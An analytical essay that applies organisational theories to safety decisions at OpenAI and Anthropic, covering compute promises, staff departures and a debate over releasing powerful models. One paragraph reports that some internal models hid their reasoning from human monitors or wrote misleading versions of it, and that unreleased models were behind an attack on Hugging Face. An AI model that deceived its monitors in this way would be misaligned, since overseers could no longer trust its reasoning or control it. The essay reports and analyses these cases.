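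These obstacles resemble what happened to the Superalignment team, which had no clear measure of the resources it was promised and ended in a reorganisation. But the samples were small and not random. Many participants worked on problems such as unfair treatment of users, not on tests for catastrophic risk. Safety staff at a frontier developer may have more power, because some are leading AI researchers whom a rival would gladly hire.

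When such people leave, they put pressure on the company, but they also lose their say in its decisions. When Leike resigned, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) lists eight other departures from OpenAI that year, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

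Until May 2024, Kahn reports, OpenAI's separation agreements also let the company take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, and people who refused to sign would lose their shares too. Altman said he had been unaware of the provision, was embarrassed by it and would have it changed. He also said OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. Even so, the rule could have kept people quiet, so the absence of public complaints before May 2024 is poor evidence that staff were satisfied.

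More senior people left OpenAI in 2026. Besides Johannes Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, Axios names Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It doesn't give their reasons, so their departures alone can't show that OpenAI was neglecting safety. If they objected to its decisions, their absence might make the next disputed release easier to approve. But a company that fears further resignations might become more careful, as Andrew Freedman suggested OpenAI had in August.

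By November the disagreement had spread to whether the companies should release their best models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had proved difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

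The article is good evidence that a serious disagreement existed, but much weaker evidence of how many people were on each side. Its more than two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small part of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to contact a reporter.

One proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would give up sales, so a desire for revenue alone doesn't explain it, but it would leave the companies' researchers with better tools than anyone else. Model III would predict more support for the proposal from research staff than from sales staff, even if both groups were equally worried. The proposal would also leave some of the danger in place. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

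On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, the spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security work. This was apparently the same six-week delay. The article therefore can't have prompted the delay, though the internal debate it describes may have. Amodei's statement that no incident caused the decision doesn't rule this out, because months of argument among colleagues are not an incident. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow that company's releases.

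### Can these theories be wrong?

An obvious objection is that one can find a routine, a quarrel or a gap between policy and practice behind almost any decision. If OpenAI had given the Superalignment team the full fifth of compute it was promised, one could have credited Sutskever's bargaining power. Allison presented his accounts of the Cuban blockade mainly to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that even the 1999 edition of Allison's book, written with Philip Zelikow, failed to explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

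By Bayes's rule, such flexibility counts against a theory. One that would have fitted ten different outcomes equally well gave the actual outcome a probability of only about 0.1. To be useful, an organisational theory has to predict details that its competitors don't. For the Superalignment team, these might be:

| Suspected cause | What OpenAI's records should show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
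| Budget routines | Other new teams also started small and grew slowly | Quarterly budgets, but no public figures for other teams |
| Decoupling | Nobody had the job of tracking the 20 per cent | One source says there was no clear measure |
| Bargaining | The team's share fell after Sutskever lost influence | Five sources say the shortage worsened; one says it was there from the start |
| Competition | All long-term research lost chips when products needed them | Leike's complaint about products, but no figures |

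Vaughan's research shows that such theories can fail. She began with a theory of misconduct but gave it up because the documents contradicted it. Her replacement theory also appeared to fit the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the wing. NASA had come to accept foam strikes on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls her book prescient because of the Columbia disaster.

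Another objection is that AI companies are much smaller than governments and that their founders often still run them. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. When Altman declared a code red two years later, he postponed advertising and other projects with a single memo, which looks a lot like one person making a decision. Anthropic's founders hold special shares and have worked together since before the company existed. Mintzberg and Waters allow for this with their "entrepreneurial" strategy, in which the plan is one leader's personal vision and the leader can change it quickly.

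Small size did not prevent the board crisis, however, and a founder controls some things more than others. Allison thought that leaders can disturb the routines of large organisations but can't control them for long. Something similar may be true of a company with a few thousand employees and several models in development at once. Treating it as one mind should work better for explaining launch dates and emergencies, which the chief executive follows closely, than for explaining how thorough a particular safety test was, since the chief executive may see only a line about it in a summary.
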